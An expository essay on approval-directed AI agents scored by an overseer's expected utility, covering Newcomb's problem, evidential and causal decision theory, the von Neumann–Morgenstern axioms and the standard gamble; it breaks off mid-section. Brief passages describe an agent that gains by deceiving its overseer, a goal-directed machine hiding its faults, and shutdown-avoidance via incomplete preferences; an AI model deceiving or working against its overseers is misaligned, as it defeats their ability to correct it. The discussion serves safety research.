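# Rewarding an agent by expected von Neumann–Morgenstern utility: the agent, its overseer and the decision theory that results

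## An agent scored by an overseer, and Newcomb's problem

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. Its most common rule is to take the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the action's possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Philosophers disagree about which probabilities to use. The two main schools, evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT), probably lead to the same action in most situations, but they lead to different ones in a family of problems named after the physicist William Newcomb.

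Suppose an overseer builds an agent that chooses actions, and she scores each action by its expected utility. She needs a decision theory to calculate the score, and the agent needs one to work out which action will score best. Whose theory does the agent end up following? Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, asked this with reinforcement learning in mind, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a system learns to choose actions that bring it a numerical reward.

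Here, the agent is the system that chooses an action, and the overseer is the person or program that then scores that action. The score, or reward, is a number R that the agent tries to maximize.

### The approval-directed agent

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed an agent of this kind in 2014. His text, which appears on Arbital as *Approval directed agents*, describes a machine, Arthur, and a human overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each possible action after considering it at length, then takes "the action with the highest expected rating."

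Christiano contrasted Arthur with a goal-directed agent, which looks for actions that bring about some state of the world. In chess, a goal-directed player makes whatever moves win, even if no human can see their point. Arthur makes the moves that Hugh would rate highly, so it plays worse if Hugh misjudges the position. Arthur's decisions are therefore limited by its own ability or Hugh's, whichever is lower. Christiano thought this limit acceptable because the rating is hypothetical. Arthur predicts what Hugh would conclude after hours of thought, perhaps with assistants and powerful computers, and the real Hugh doesn't have to do that thinking.

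Christiano hoped that approval-directed agents would tolerate mistakes. A goal-directed machine given the wrong goal may work against its users and hide the fault, whereas if Hugh rates carelessly, Arthur merely performs poorly. Christiano counted a bad decision theory among these mistakes. A goal-directed machine might never repair one, but an approval-directed machine would handle an unforeseen case in whatever way its overseer most approved of. This argument assumes that the agent adopts its overseer's decision theory, which is the point in question.

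The idea still has followers. Filan (2025) interviewed David Lindner of Google DeepMind about MONA, a training method that optimises a system's actions one step at a time, using a human's judgement of whether each action is generally good. A 2026 essay, *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, tries to separate Christiano's idea from IDA, the training scheme he later built around it. The essay distinguishes an agent that maximises a human's future approval, and so can gain by deceiving her, from one whose plans need her present approval. She would reject a plan to deceive her. The essay concedes that no person could inspect the billions of plans involved, and that a learned substitute for her would share her ignorance.

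Hugh's ratings should reflect how good or bad each outcome would be. In Christiano's example, Arthur estimates that a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes that Hugh knows whether it will hold. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to every other, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has 0.01, so Arthur drives. These ratings leave out how bad a collapse would be. If Hugh instead gives 1 for a safe crossing, 0 for a collapse and 0.995 for staying put, the expected rating of driving is still 0.99, but staying put now has the higher rating.

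In the example, a safe crossing and a collapse are outcomes. Driving across is a lottery, a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, here 99% for a safe crossing and 1% for a collapse. A von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) utility function U assigns a number to each outcome so that the expected value of U ranks lotteries exactly as the overseer's preferences do. The expected value of U for a lottery is the sum of its outcomes' numbers, each multiplied by the outcome's probability.

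Oesterheld simplifies Christiano's agent. The agent already has a model of the world and makes a single choice, which the overseer then scores. Oesterheld drops Hugh's long hypothetical reflection, along with a condition that Christiano seems to have regarded as crucial, that the overseer look only at the action and never at its consequences. Oesterheld's overseer may also observe part of the world before scoring. The score is the overseer's estimate of U, which depends only on how the world turns out. Oesterheld sets aside schemes that reward certain actions for their own sake, because people who use machines usually care about results, such as whether a car arrives on time or injures somebody.

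### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick first published Newcomb's problem in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. The clear box holds $1,000, and the opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already examined the agent, forecast its choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it forecast one-boxing. The agent knows all of this, including that the predictor is right 90% of the time. Nozick wrote only of enormous confidence in the predictor. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, chose 90% so that they could calculate with it, and Oesterheld uses the same figure.

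| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) lists several conditions the story needs. The predictor cannot see the future. It fills the boxes before the agent deliberates, and nobody can change the contents afterwards. The agent has ample time to reconsider. It plays only once, so it has no reputation to build. It cares only about the money in the problem, and its utility is proportional to the amount, so one dollar can count as one unit of utility.

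The standard reading of "right 90% of the time" is that the predictor is right about 90% of the people who take one box and 90% of those who take both. Isaac Levi pointed out in 1975 that a good overall record is a weaker condition. If 95 people in 100 take both boxes, a predictor that always predicts both is right 95% of the time, but its prediction gives no information about any particular person, so the puzzle disappears.

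### Two expected utilities

EDT tells the agent to choose the action a with the highest value of

E[U | a] = Σ u · P(U = u | a),

where the sum runs over the possible amounts of utility u. The bar means "given that": the probabilities are those that hold on the news that the agent takes a. On the news that it takes one box, the opaque box is full with probability 0.9. On the news that it takes both, that probability is 0.1. Hence:

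- one box: 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000
- both boxes: 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000

An agent that follows EDT takes one box, because that has a much higher expected value. It would do the same if the predictor were far less than 90% accurate. With accuracy p, one box is worth p × 1,000,000 and both are worth (1 − p) × 1,000,000 + 1,000, so one-boxing is better whenever p exceeds 0.5005. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) make the general point that if the stakes are high enough, the predictor only has to be slightly better than chance.

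CDT replaces the news of the action with an intervention. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

E[U | do(a)] = Σ u · P(U = u | do(a)).

The expression do(a), which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that something outside the system sets the action to a, whatever would otherwise have produced it. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) describes a causal model as a set of equations, one for each variable, with the variable's causes on the right-hand side. To intervene on a variable, one deletes its equation and replaces the variable with the chosen value in the other equations.

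In Sjölander's example, a genetic lesion makes people more likely to smoke and more likely to develop cancer. In the usual version, smoking itself is harmless. Someone's smoking is then evidence that she has the lesion, and so that she is at higher risk of cancer, but making her smoke would not change her genes or her risk.

Newcomb's problem has the same shape. Four equations describe it:

- disposition := whatever made the agent the way it is
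- forecast := a function of the disposition, plus the predictor's errors
- action := a function of the disposition, plus whatever else sways the agent
- utility := the payoff for this action and this forecast

News of the action is evidence about the disposition, and through it about the forecast. The intervention do(one box) deletes the third equation and puts "one box" into the fourth. The disposition and the forecast stay as they were, and so does the probability that the opaque box is full. Write q for that probability:

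- one box: q × 1,000,000
- both boxes: q × 1,001,000 + (1 − q) × 1,000 = q × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Taking both boxes is worth 1,000 more whatever q is, so an agent that follows CDT can decide without working out q. The size of q depends on the probability the agent gives to one-boxing. If that probability is one half, q is 0.5, and one-boxing is worth 500,000 while taking both is worth 501,000. If the agent is 95% sure that it will take both, q falls to 0.14 and the values are 140,000 and 141,000.

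### Why the dispute persists

One-boxers point out that people who take one box leave with $900,000 on average, while people who take both leave with $101,000. A theory of how to pursue one's goals seems to have failed if its followers reliably achieve less of what they want. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) says that with a reliable predictor, EDT agents almost always leave as millionaires and CDT agents almost never do.

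Two-boxers reply that the money is already in the box or it isn't, and that either way an agent that leaves the clear box behind gives up $1,000 for nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* reports that they attribute the one-boxers' wealth to an odd situation that rewards irrational choices. Nozick had a parallel case, which Schmidtz and Wright retell. Joe does not know which of two men is his father. One of them had an inheritable disease that goes with a leaning towards academic life. Joe would rather be an academic, but a career in athletics would be evidence that he is the other man's son. Nozick thought it wild to choose athletics for that reason, since no career can change who Joe's father is.

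Ellery Eells tried to resolve the conflict between EDT and CDT by arguing that EDT, properly applied, also leads to two-boxing. A reflective agent knows its own beliefs and desires. If these produced both the forecast and the choice, the choice gives the agent no further evidence about what is in the box. If this were true of every such problem, behaviour would be the same whichever theory the overseer or its agent used. But the argument depends on self-knowledge that some agents lack, and it can fail where the predictor understands the agent's decision-making better than the agent does. Oesterheld also rejects the claim that the two theories always agree.

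Nozick, quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Newcomb's Problem*, found that the people he asked split almost evenly, with each half thinking the other silly. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that 31% of 1,071 philosophers favoured one box and 39% two, while 21% of the 48 decision theorists favoured one and 73% two. Neal favours taking both boxes with any predictor that present technology could supply. But he thinks a near-perfect predictor would have to simulate the agent's thoughts. The agent could not then tell whether it was the original or the simulation, and its choice might well cause the million to be there, so even CDT would favour one box.

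### The theory people want and the theory a design implements

Such a predictor is less exotic for software. Oesterheld notes that anyone who can copy a program's source code can easily set up Newcomb's problem for it, and that successful programs normally exist in many copies. He divides the resulting problem for AI research into two questions. The first is which decision theory people want a machine to follow. The second is how decision theories map onto actual designs, so that one could build a chosen theory into a machine or recognise the theory an existing machine follows.

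A large literature deals with what people should want, and the answer may be different for machines. Under both EDT and CDT, for instance, it can be rational for an agent to rewrite itself to follow a slightly different theory. A designer who accepts CDT for her own choices might therefore have reason to build an agent that follows another theory.

The rest of this discussion is about which decision theory a design implements, a question we can investigate without settling how many boxes an agent should take. For an agent with an overseer, the answer depends on what the overseer sees before it gives the score.

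## Checking that the overseer's preferences fit a utility function

An overseer who scores actions by expected utility needs a utility function, and she may not have one. Christiano's bridge example rates a safe crossing 1, staying put 0.995 and a collapse 0. These ratings suit an overseer who prefers driving only if the chance of a collapse is below 0.5%. An overseer with different preferences has to change the ratings, and some preferences can't be represented by any ratings.

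The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences fit a utility function. They have to meet four conditions, or axioms. It's the overseer who has to meet them. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, consider a designer who rewards a separate agent, and who may observe more than the agent does. The axioms then apply to the designer's preferences, and the agent only has to maximise the number it receives. (They add a fifth axiom for sequences of decisions.)

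### Four axioms and a question for each

Let L, M and N be lotteries. L ≿ M means that the overseer finds L at least as good as M, L ≻ M that she prefers L, and L ~ M that she finds them equally good. The mixture pL + (1 − p)N gives L with probability p and N otherwise. Only the final probabilities matter, so a 50% chance of a 50% chance of a prize is the same as a 25% chance of the prize.

| Axiom | In symbols | In words | A question for the overseer |
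|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | L ≿ M or M ≿ L (or both) | She can compare any two lotteries. | Which of these two is better, or are they equally good? |
| Transitivity | If L ≿ M and M ≿ N, then L ≿ N | Her comparisons form a single ranking. | You put L above M and M above N. Do you put L above N? |
| Continuity | If L ≿ M ≿ N, then pL + (1 − p)N ~ M for some p from 0 to 1 | Some mixture of a better and a worse lottery is exactly as good as one in between. | What chance of a collapse would make driving exactly as good as staying put? |
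| Independence | For 0 < p < 1, L ≿ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≿ pM + (1 − p)N | Mixing the same thing into both lotteries does not change their ranking. | You prefer an apple to a banana. One coin gives an apple on heads, the other a banana, and both give chocolate on tails. Which would you rather flip? |

The fruit and chocolate example comes from Bowling and colleagues. The two coins in their question have the same weight. Under independence, the overseer must choose the apple coin whatever that weight is.

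The overseer can answer the completeness question with "equally good" but not with "I can't compare them." Some people say one when they mean the other, so it helps to ask whether a small bonus added to one option would make them prefer it. If they really consider the options equally good, it would.

### The theorem and its history

Take a finite list of outcomes. The overseer's preferences between lotteries over these outcomes satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function U, with one number for each outcome, such that

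L ≿ M exactly when E[U | L] ≥ E[U | M].

Here E[U | L] is the expected value of U under lottery L. Another function V represents the same preferences if and only if V = cU + d for some numbers c > 0 and d. This positive affine transformation changes the scale of U and moves its zero point.

Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that rational people maximise the expected value of some function of what they stand to gain. According to the HET Website, a guide to the history of economic thought, von Neumann and Morgenstern's major impact came from their attempt to base this idea on axioms about preferences between lotteries. They published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* in 1944 and added the proof of their theorem in the 1947 edition. Their axioms left independence implicit, and later writers stated it separately. Bowling and colleagues note that people long regarded independence as an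 unlikely axiom and therefore doubted the theorem.

In 1953 Israel Herstein and John Milnor extended the theorem from lotteries to any set whose members one can mix in proportions. Denti (2015) explains in *Expected Utility*, his MIT lecture notes, that Herstein and Milnor wanted a continuity axiom that did not depend on any notion of closeness between lotteries. They also used a much weaker independence axiom, which covers only half-and-half mixtures of equally good lotteries. This makes their proof harder.

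### Why the axioms are enough

For a finite list of outcomes, the proof builds U out of the overseer's own answers.

Because her preferences are complete and transitive, she can rank the outcomes from a best one, b, to a worst one, w. If b and w are equally good, then so is everything else, and U can be constant. Otherwise, b ≻ w. Let B(p) be the lottery that gives b with probability p and w with probability 1 − p.

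Independence implies that the overseer prefers a higher chance of the best outcome, b. For example, B(0.7) and B(0.5) can each be represented by 100 equally likely tickets. Both lotteries give b on the same 50 tickets and w on another 30. On the remaining 20, B(0.7) gives b and B(0.5) gives w. The 80 shared tickets are the common part N in the axiom, so she must rank the lotteries as she ranks b and w. Since she prefers b to w, B(0.7) ≻ B(0.5). The same argument works for any two chances of b.

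Every outcome x lies between b and w, so by continuity there is some p for which she finds B(p) exactly as good as x. There is only one such p, because a higher p would make B(p) better than x and a lower p would make it worse. We define U(x) as this p. Then U(b) = 1 and U(w) = 0, and in the bridge example U(staying put) = 0.995 means that she finds staying put exactly as good as a 99.5% chance of a safe crossing with a 0.5% chance of a collapse.

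Denti derives the matching chance from a weaker form of continuity. One set contains the chances p at which B(p) is at least as good as x, and another contains those at which it is at most as good. Every p from 0 to 1 belongs to at least one of these sets by completeness, and each set includes its own boundary by continuity. Two such sets cannot cover the whole interval unless they share a value of p, and at that value B(p) ~ x.

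Substitution also requires independence. Suppose a lottery gives a 50% chance of a safe crossing, a 40% chance of staying put and a 10% chance of a collapse. Staying put is exactly as good as B(0.995), so by independence the overseer can replace it with B(0.995) without making the lottery better or worse. The new lottery contains only the best and worst outcomes, and its chance of a safe crossing is 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.995 = 0.898.

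The general case is the same. If L gives outcomes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, replace each xᵢ by B(U(xᵢ)), one at a time. Each replacement leaves the lottery equally good by independence, and transitivity links the first lottery to the last. At the end, the chance of b is

p₁U(x₁) + … + pₙU(xₙ) = E[U | L].

So every lottery L is exactly as good as B(E[U | L]). By transitivity, she can compare L with M by comparing B(E[U | L]) with B(E[U | M]). The one with the higher chance of b is better, so she prefers whichever of L and M has the higher expected utility.

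For the other half of the theorem, suppose the overseer ranks lotteries by the expected value of some U. Her preferences are complete and transitive because the ordering of real numbers is. The expected utility of pL + (1 − p)N is p × E[U | L] + (1 − p) × E[U | N]. Replacing L with M changes only the first term, which gives independence. If M ranks between L and N, some weighted average of the expected utilities of L and N equals that of M, which gives continuity.

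Uniqueness is a separate part of the proof in the textbook appendix by Peterson, in *Proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem*. It follows quickly from the construction. Suppose that the expected value of V also represents her preferences. She finds x exactly as good as B(U(x)), so V must give them the same value:

V(x) = U(x) × V(b) + (1 − U(x)) × V(w) = V(w) + (V(b) − V(w)) × U(x).

This is U multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. The bridge ratings 1, 0.995 and 0 could therefore be replaced by 0, −0.5 and −100, but not by their cubes, 1, 0.985 and 0. The cubes keep the three outcomes in the same order, but a drive with a 99% chance of success would score 0.99 and staying put would score 0.985, so the agent would drive when its overseer wanted it to stay.

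U doesn't measure felt satisfaction either. A rating of 0.995 for staying put indicates which gamble the overseer would accept in exchange, and she may give that rating even if she feels almost nothing about staying put.

### Preferences that run in a circle

If an overseer violates one of the axioms, the theorem implies that no U fits her preferences, but not that she ought to satisfy the axioms. The best-known argument that she ought to is the money pump, a series of offers that leads someone to pay for what she could have kept for free, even though she knew about all the offers in advance. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) constructs money pumps against people who violate completeness, transitivity or independence, and something close to one against people who violate continuity.

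His opening example is set in 1955. A dean has three contracts: A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the first job has more prestige and pays only a little less. But he prefers C to A, because it pays a lot more. He already has A. The dean charges him $20 to swap A for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. The candidate then has his first contract back and is $60 poorer.

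An overseer with these preferences can't give the contracts scores that match them, because A would need a higher score than B, B than C, and C than A. If she instead compares two options at a time and drops the loser, any of the three can win. C wins if she starts with A and B, A wins if she starts with B and C, and B wins if she starts with A and C. The agent's behaviour would therefore depend on the order in which its options were listed.

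Critics of the money pump reply that a person with foresight would avoid the dean's trap by reasoning backwards from the last offer. Once he has B, he will pay to get A, so accepting B means ending up with A minus the fee. He prefers C to that, so he stops at C and never pays to get A back. Gustafsson therefore changes the offers. The candidate can now pay a small fee at the start to keep A and receive no further offers. If he refuses, the dean will offer him B in exchange for A, and if he refuses that too, C in exchange for A. He would accept C at the last offer, so the offer before it is a choice between B and C, and he would take B. His choice at the start is therefore between B and A minus the fee. He prefers A even after the fee, so he pays, although he could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

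Another objection is that the candidate could resolve at the start to refuse every offer. Gustafsson answers that when the last offer comes, the candidate prefers C to A, so sticking to the plan means acting against his own preference. If making the plan changed his preferences, he escaped by giving up the circular ones, which is what the argument is meant to show he should do. A further objection is that anybody could be exploited through an endless series of offers. For example, a person might be offered more and more money, but have to give it all back and pay extra if they accept every offer. Gustafsson replies that a person who foresaw accepting every later offer would refuse the first.

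The argument about plans depends on whether an option that is no longer available should affect a later choice. An overseer with circular preferences doesn't have to settle this to see that her scheme has a problem, because no set of scores can match those preferences, whether or not anyone ever makes her an offer.

A less obvious kind of intransitivity is probably more common. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can taste the difference between one and three, and prefers three. If she cares only about taste, she is indifferent within each of the first two pairs, so all three cups need the same score, but three lumps must also score higher than one. Similarly, Denti points out that anyone with transitive preferences who is indifferent to every difference in money below some tiny amount must be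 indifferent between nothing and a billion dollars. An overseer who rates two very similar outcomes as equal should therefore ask herself whether they are equally good or she just can't see the difference.

### Options the overseer can't compare

The completeness axiom requires people to rank every pair of options. Many people can't, and Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, thought this reasonable. He found completeness the most questionable of the axioms, even as a standard for rational people. For example, someone might prefer a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, and prefer the lottery if those chances were swapped, but still be unwilling to name the chances at which the cocoa and the lottery are equally good.

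If coffee has a utility of 0 and tea a utility of 1, the lotteries have expected utilities of 0.25 and 0.75, and any utility for cocoa between those two numbers is consistent with everything this person has said. Suppose he oversees an agent that must choose between cocoa and an even chance of coffee or tea. The even chance has an expected utility of 0.5. The overseer could give cocoa a utility of 0.3 or 0.7, and the agent's choice depends on which number he happens to pick.

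Aumann showed that much of utility theory still holds without completeness. There is still a function whose expected value is higher for L than for M whenever the overseer prefers L to M. But a higher expected value for L no longer implies that she prefers it, because she can have no preference between the two. Many different functions also meet this condition. In a correction to *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1964) withdrew one of the paper's theorems as stated and showed that it holds under a stronger form of continuity, or if a finite number of linear functions define the preferences.

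*Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2001) represents such preferences by a set of utility functions. The overseer finds L at least as good as M exactly when every function in the set gives L at least as high an expected value. The set describes her preferences accurately, but it doesn't give the agent a single score to maximise. A designer could pick one function that agrees with all her preferences. The agent would then never choose an option when she preferred another available one, but the designer would have ranked options for her that she hadn't ranked herself.

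Gustafsson defends completeness by pointing out that it doesn't require having an opinion about every pair of options in advance. An overseer only needs a way to reach a ranking when asked, just as a calculator can work out a sum without having stored the answer.

Gustafsson also offers a money pump. Suppose someone has A, can't compare it with B, and still can't compare them if A comes with a small fee. She may swap A for B, since she doesn't prefer A. Then she may swap B for A minus the fee, since she doesn't prefer B, and end up with less than she started with. Nothing forced her to accept either swap, however, and Gustafsson agrees this is a poor way to exploit anyone. He has a longer scheme, with four choices, that does force her to pay, assuming that she avoids any option that might leave her worse off and can't leave her better off, and that her earlier plans have no bearing on her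 later choices.

That scheme also fails if she abandons a plan only when she prefers to. But Gustafsson thinks rationality doesn't require her to keep a plan just because she has no preference for abandoning it. This objection matters less for a machine, because a designer can build it to keep its plans whether or not rationality requires that.

Some recent AI safety proposals deliberately give agents incomplete preferences. In one, training produces an agent that has preferences between futures in which it runs for the same length of time, but not between futures of different lengths. This is meant to keep the agent from giving up anything to delay or hasten its own shutdown. Such an agent can't be maximising a single score across all its possible futures.

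### Allais's choices

The French economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known challenge to independence in 1953. Imagine 100 numbered tickets, of which you will draw one. Each lottery assigns prizes to the tickets as follows:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| L₂ | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| L₃ | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
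| L₄ | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people prefer L₁ to L₂, because they don't want to risk a guaranteed $1 million. They also prefer L₄ to L₃, because they will probably win nothing in either case and $5 million is a much bigger prize.

Write u₀, u₁ and u₅ for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. A preference for L₁ over L₂ requires

u₁ > 0.01u₀ + 0.10u₅ + 0.89u₁, or 0.11u₁ > 0.01u₀ + 0.10u₅.

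A preference for L₄ over L₃ requires

0.90u₀ + 0.10u₅ > 0.11u₁ + 0.89u₀, or 0.01u₀ + 0.10u₅ > 0.11u₁.

These contradict each other, whatever the three utilities are. Risk aversion doesn't explain the choices, since an expected-utility maximiser can be as risk-averse as she likes by giving the extra $4 million very little utility.

No choice of U makes the agent follow both of this overseer's preferences. With u₀ = 0 and u₁ = 1, if u₅ is below 1.1, the agent takes L₁ over L₂, as she wishes, but it also takes L₃ over L₄. If u₅ is above 1.1, it takes L₄ over L₃, as she wishes, but it also takes L₂ over L₁.

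Defenders of independence argue that the prize on tickets 12–100 can't be a reason to prefer one lottery in a pair to the other, because both lotteries give the same prize on those tickets. The two pairs are identical on the remaining tickets. People who choose as Allais predicted reply that the prize on tickets 12–100 does matter, because it determines whether L₁ guarantees a million. They say that drawing ticket 1 after turning down a guaranteed million would be worse than an ordinary failure to win.

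If an overseer feels this way, she can list "nothing, after turning down a certain million" as a separate outcome. If that outcome has a utility of −2 and $5 million has a utility of 1.2, L₂ is worth 0.99 against 1 for L₁, and L₄ is worth 0.12 against 0.11 for L₃, so both preferences fit. But if she could split outcomes freely, any preferences would satisfy the axioms. Gustafsson would let her split an outcome only if it is rational to care about the difference. The designer has to decide whether the agent should give up money to spare its overseer this regret.

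Gustafsson's money pump for independence is easier to follow with simpler numbers. Suppose someone prefers $1 million for certain to a coin toss for $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. Her ticket gives her a two-in-three chance of the coin toss and otherwise nothing, so overall she has a one-in-three chance of $3 million. A trader tells her that if she reaches the coin toss, he will offer her $1 million instead. She can also pay him a small fee now not to make the offer.

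She knows that she would accept the million, so not paying effectively leaves her with a two-in-three chance of $1 million. She prefers her original ticket to that, even after a small fee. So she pays, although she could have kept the ticket for free by refusing both offers.

This pump works against people whose preference reverses when they mix in a common prize. The theorem also excludes people whose preference merely turns into indifference, and to cover them Gustafsson has to assume completeness, transitivity and a further principle about which lotteries are plainly better. As with the argument for transitivity, someone who thinks the risks she has already run are relevant to what she should do next can avoid the pump, here by sticking to her original plan and refusing the million. Gustafsson regards those risks as sunk costs. Economists have devised other rules that allow Allais's choices,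 but an overseer who follows one of them isn't scoring by the expected value of U.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries have known probabilities, whereas an overseer usually has to estimate them. In Daniel Ellsberg's example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Offered a $100 prize for a correct bet on one draw, many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference implies that the probability of black is below one third, and the second that it is above one third. If an overseer dislikes unknown chances in this way, no single set of probabilities fits her preferences, whatever utilities she chooses.

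### An outcome that no gain could offset

Some overseers will answer the continuity question by refusing to name a chance. Suppose an overseer prefers a safe crossing to staying put, but would not accept any chance of a collapse, however small, in order to cross. If a safe crossing is rated 1 and a collapse 0, staying put must score higher than any chance of a safe crossing short of certainty, even 99.9999%, so its rating must be at least 1. But the overseer prefers a safe crossing to staying put, so the rating must also be below 1, and no number meets both conditions.

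If she settles for a rating of 0.999999, the agent will drive as soon as it thinks the chance of a collapse is below one in a million. If she instead rates a collapse at minus infinity, every action with any chance of a collapse also has an expected utility of minus infinity, so the agent treats a one-in-a-million risk and an even chance as equally bad. A two-part score would avoid this by comparing the chance of a collapse first and using everything else only to break ties. But two actions seldom carry exactly the same risk, so the agent would hardly ever consider whether the car arrived on time.

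Gustafsson uses the example of someone who prefers two candy bars to one, but won't accept any chance of sudden death to get the second. He objects that she would pay the same sum to remove a risk of death however small the risk was, so a trader could take her money and give her almost nothing in return. Gustafsson concedes that this is less compelling than an ordinary money pump, because she does get something for her money. If she thinks death is infinitely worse than losing a candy bar, she won't regard the payment as a mistake. But by the same reasoning she should pay any finite sum to reduce the risk slightly, which looks fanatical.

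We should therefore ask an overseer about much smaller chances before concluding that she violates continuity. Someone who refuses a one-in-a-thousand risk of a bridge collapse may accept a one-in-a-billion risk, since she probably crosses bridges herself and so already accepts some risk of collapse. A utility function can represent both choices if it places the collapse far enough below the other outcomes.

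## Measuring the utilities and setting the scale of the scores

An overseer whose preferences fit a utility function still has to measure the utilities. The proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem suggests a method, which health economists call the standard gamble and use to assign utilities to states of health.

### The standard gamble

Suppose the overseer is responsible for a delivery car and cares about three outcomes: the parcel arrives on time, it arrives late, or the car injures somebody. She can measure her utilities as follows:

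1. Give the best outcome, "on time", a utility of 1, and the worst, "injury", a utility of 0.
2. Imagine a choice between "late" for certain and a gamble that gives "on time" with probability p and "injury" otherwise.
3. If she prefers "late", raise p. If she prefers the gamble, lower it.
4. Stop when she finds the two equally good. The gamble's expected utility is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, so U(late) = p.

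If there are more outcomes, she repeats the last three steps for each one. The descriptions should be precise, because if "injury" could mean a bruise or a broken spine, her answer will depend on which she has in mind.

Asking people to make a series of choices gives more consistent answers than asking them to name p directly. *QALYs without bias* (Lipman, Brouwer and Attema, 2019) used four successive choices, each of which halved the range in which p could lie. This leaves a range of about six percentage points, which is much too wide for the car. If the overseer would accept a late parcel to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of injury, she needs about 20 halvings, and few people have an intuitive sense of such small chances.

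An intermediate outcome can help her compare outcomes when the risks are very small. Suppose she finds "late" as good as a gamble with a 0.1% chance of denting a parked car, and the dent as good as a gamble with a 0.1% chance of injury, where both gambles otherwise give "on time". The dent then has a utility of 0.999, and "late" has a utility of 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 0.999 = 0.999999. This makes "late" equivalent to a one-in-a-million chance of injury, although she only had to consider chances of one in a thousand.

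Rounding errors in a computer can also make utilities this close together look equal. *Individual Utilities of Life Satisfaction Reveal Inequality Aversion Unrelated to Political Alignment* applies the standard gamble to six states, the worst of which is death. If death is 0 and the best state is 1, a very cautious person's other utilities can be close enough to 1 for this to happen. The study therefore sets death at 0 and the next worst state at 1 for its calculations, and rescales the results afterwards.

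### Why the answers tend to be too high

The standard gamble usually gives higher utilities than another common method, the time trade-off, in which people say how many years in full health would be as good as, say, 20 years with an illness. Someone who answers 16 gives life with the illness a weight of 16/20, or 0.8.

Prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people actually choose, explains the difference in two ways. People tend to treat the sure outcome as something they already have, so the bad result of the gamble looks like a loss, and they give losses more weight than gains. They also give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. They therefore undervalue a gamble with a 99% chance of success compared with a sure thing, and ask for a higher p to make up for it. This preference for sure things, known as the certainty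 effect, also helps to explain Allais's choices.

Lipman and colleagues correct for both tendencies with the formula

U = w⁺(p) / (w⁺(p) + λ × w⁻(1 − p)).

Here λ is how many times as heavily a loss weighs as an equal gain, and w⁺ and w⁻ are the weights that the person gives to the probabilities of gains and losses. If λ is 1 and the weights equal the probabilities, then U = p. If the overseer answers p = 0.999, weighs losses twice as heavily as gains and doesn't distort probabilities, then U(late) is 0.999 / (0.999 + 2 × 0.001), or about 0.998. The agent would then accept a risk of injury of up to 0.2% to avoid being late, compared with 0.1% if it used her uncorrected answer.

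Lipman and colleagues tested the correction on 99 students in Rotterdam. The students imagined living in perfect health until 50 and then spending their remaining 20 years with an illness. They valued three such illnesses by both methods, and the researchers separately measured each student's loss aversion and probability weighting. The two methods gave significantly different values at first, but the correction removed the differences for all three illnesses. The illnesses were fairly mild and the students only imagined having them, so the size of the correction may differ for an overseer thinking about injuries.

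She can check her own answers for the bias by reversing the question. Suppose she finds a 30-minute delay exactly as good as a gamble with a 99.9% chance of arriving on time. Later, she names the delay that would be exactly as good as that gamble. If she is consistent, she will say 30 minutes. Sugden (2022), in *Debiasing or regularisation*, reports that people usually name a better outcome the second time, which here means a shorter delay. They seem more averse to risk when they answer with a probability than with an outcome.

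An overseer who gives inconsistent answers has to decide which to use. In 2001 Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto Prades and Peter Wakker proposed estimating how loss aversion and probability weighting affect people's answers, correcting for both, and using the resulting utilities. Sugden objects to calling these people's true preferences. Expected utility theory requires a person's preferences to be consistent, but it doesn't determine which consistent set is hers. He thinks the procedure is defensible as a way for public decision-makers to construct a consistent measure that stays close to what people choose. An overseer who corrects her answers is likewise deciding what her agent should maximise. Bleichrodt and his co-authors thought that, when there was time, it was better to show people their inconsistent answers and ask them to reconsider. That should be practical for one overseer with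 a short list of outcomes.

### Why a ranking is not enough

This measurement is necessary because the overseer can't simply tell the agent which action is best, as Christiano's bridge example shows. The table gives both kinds of rating from that example, in which Hugh knows whether the bridge will hold and Arthur doesn't.

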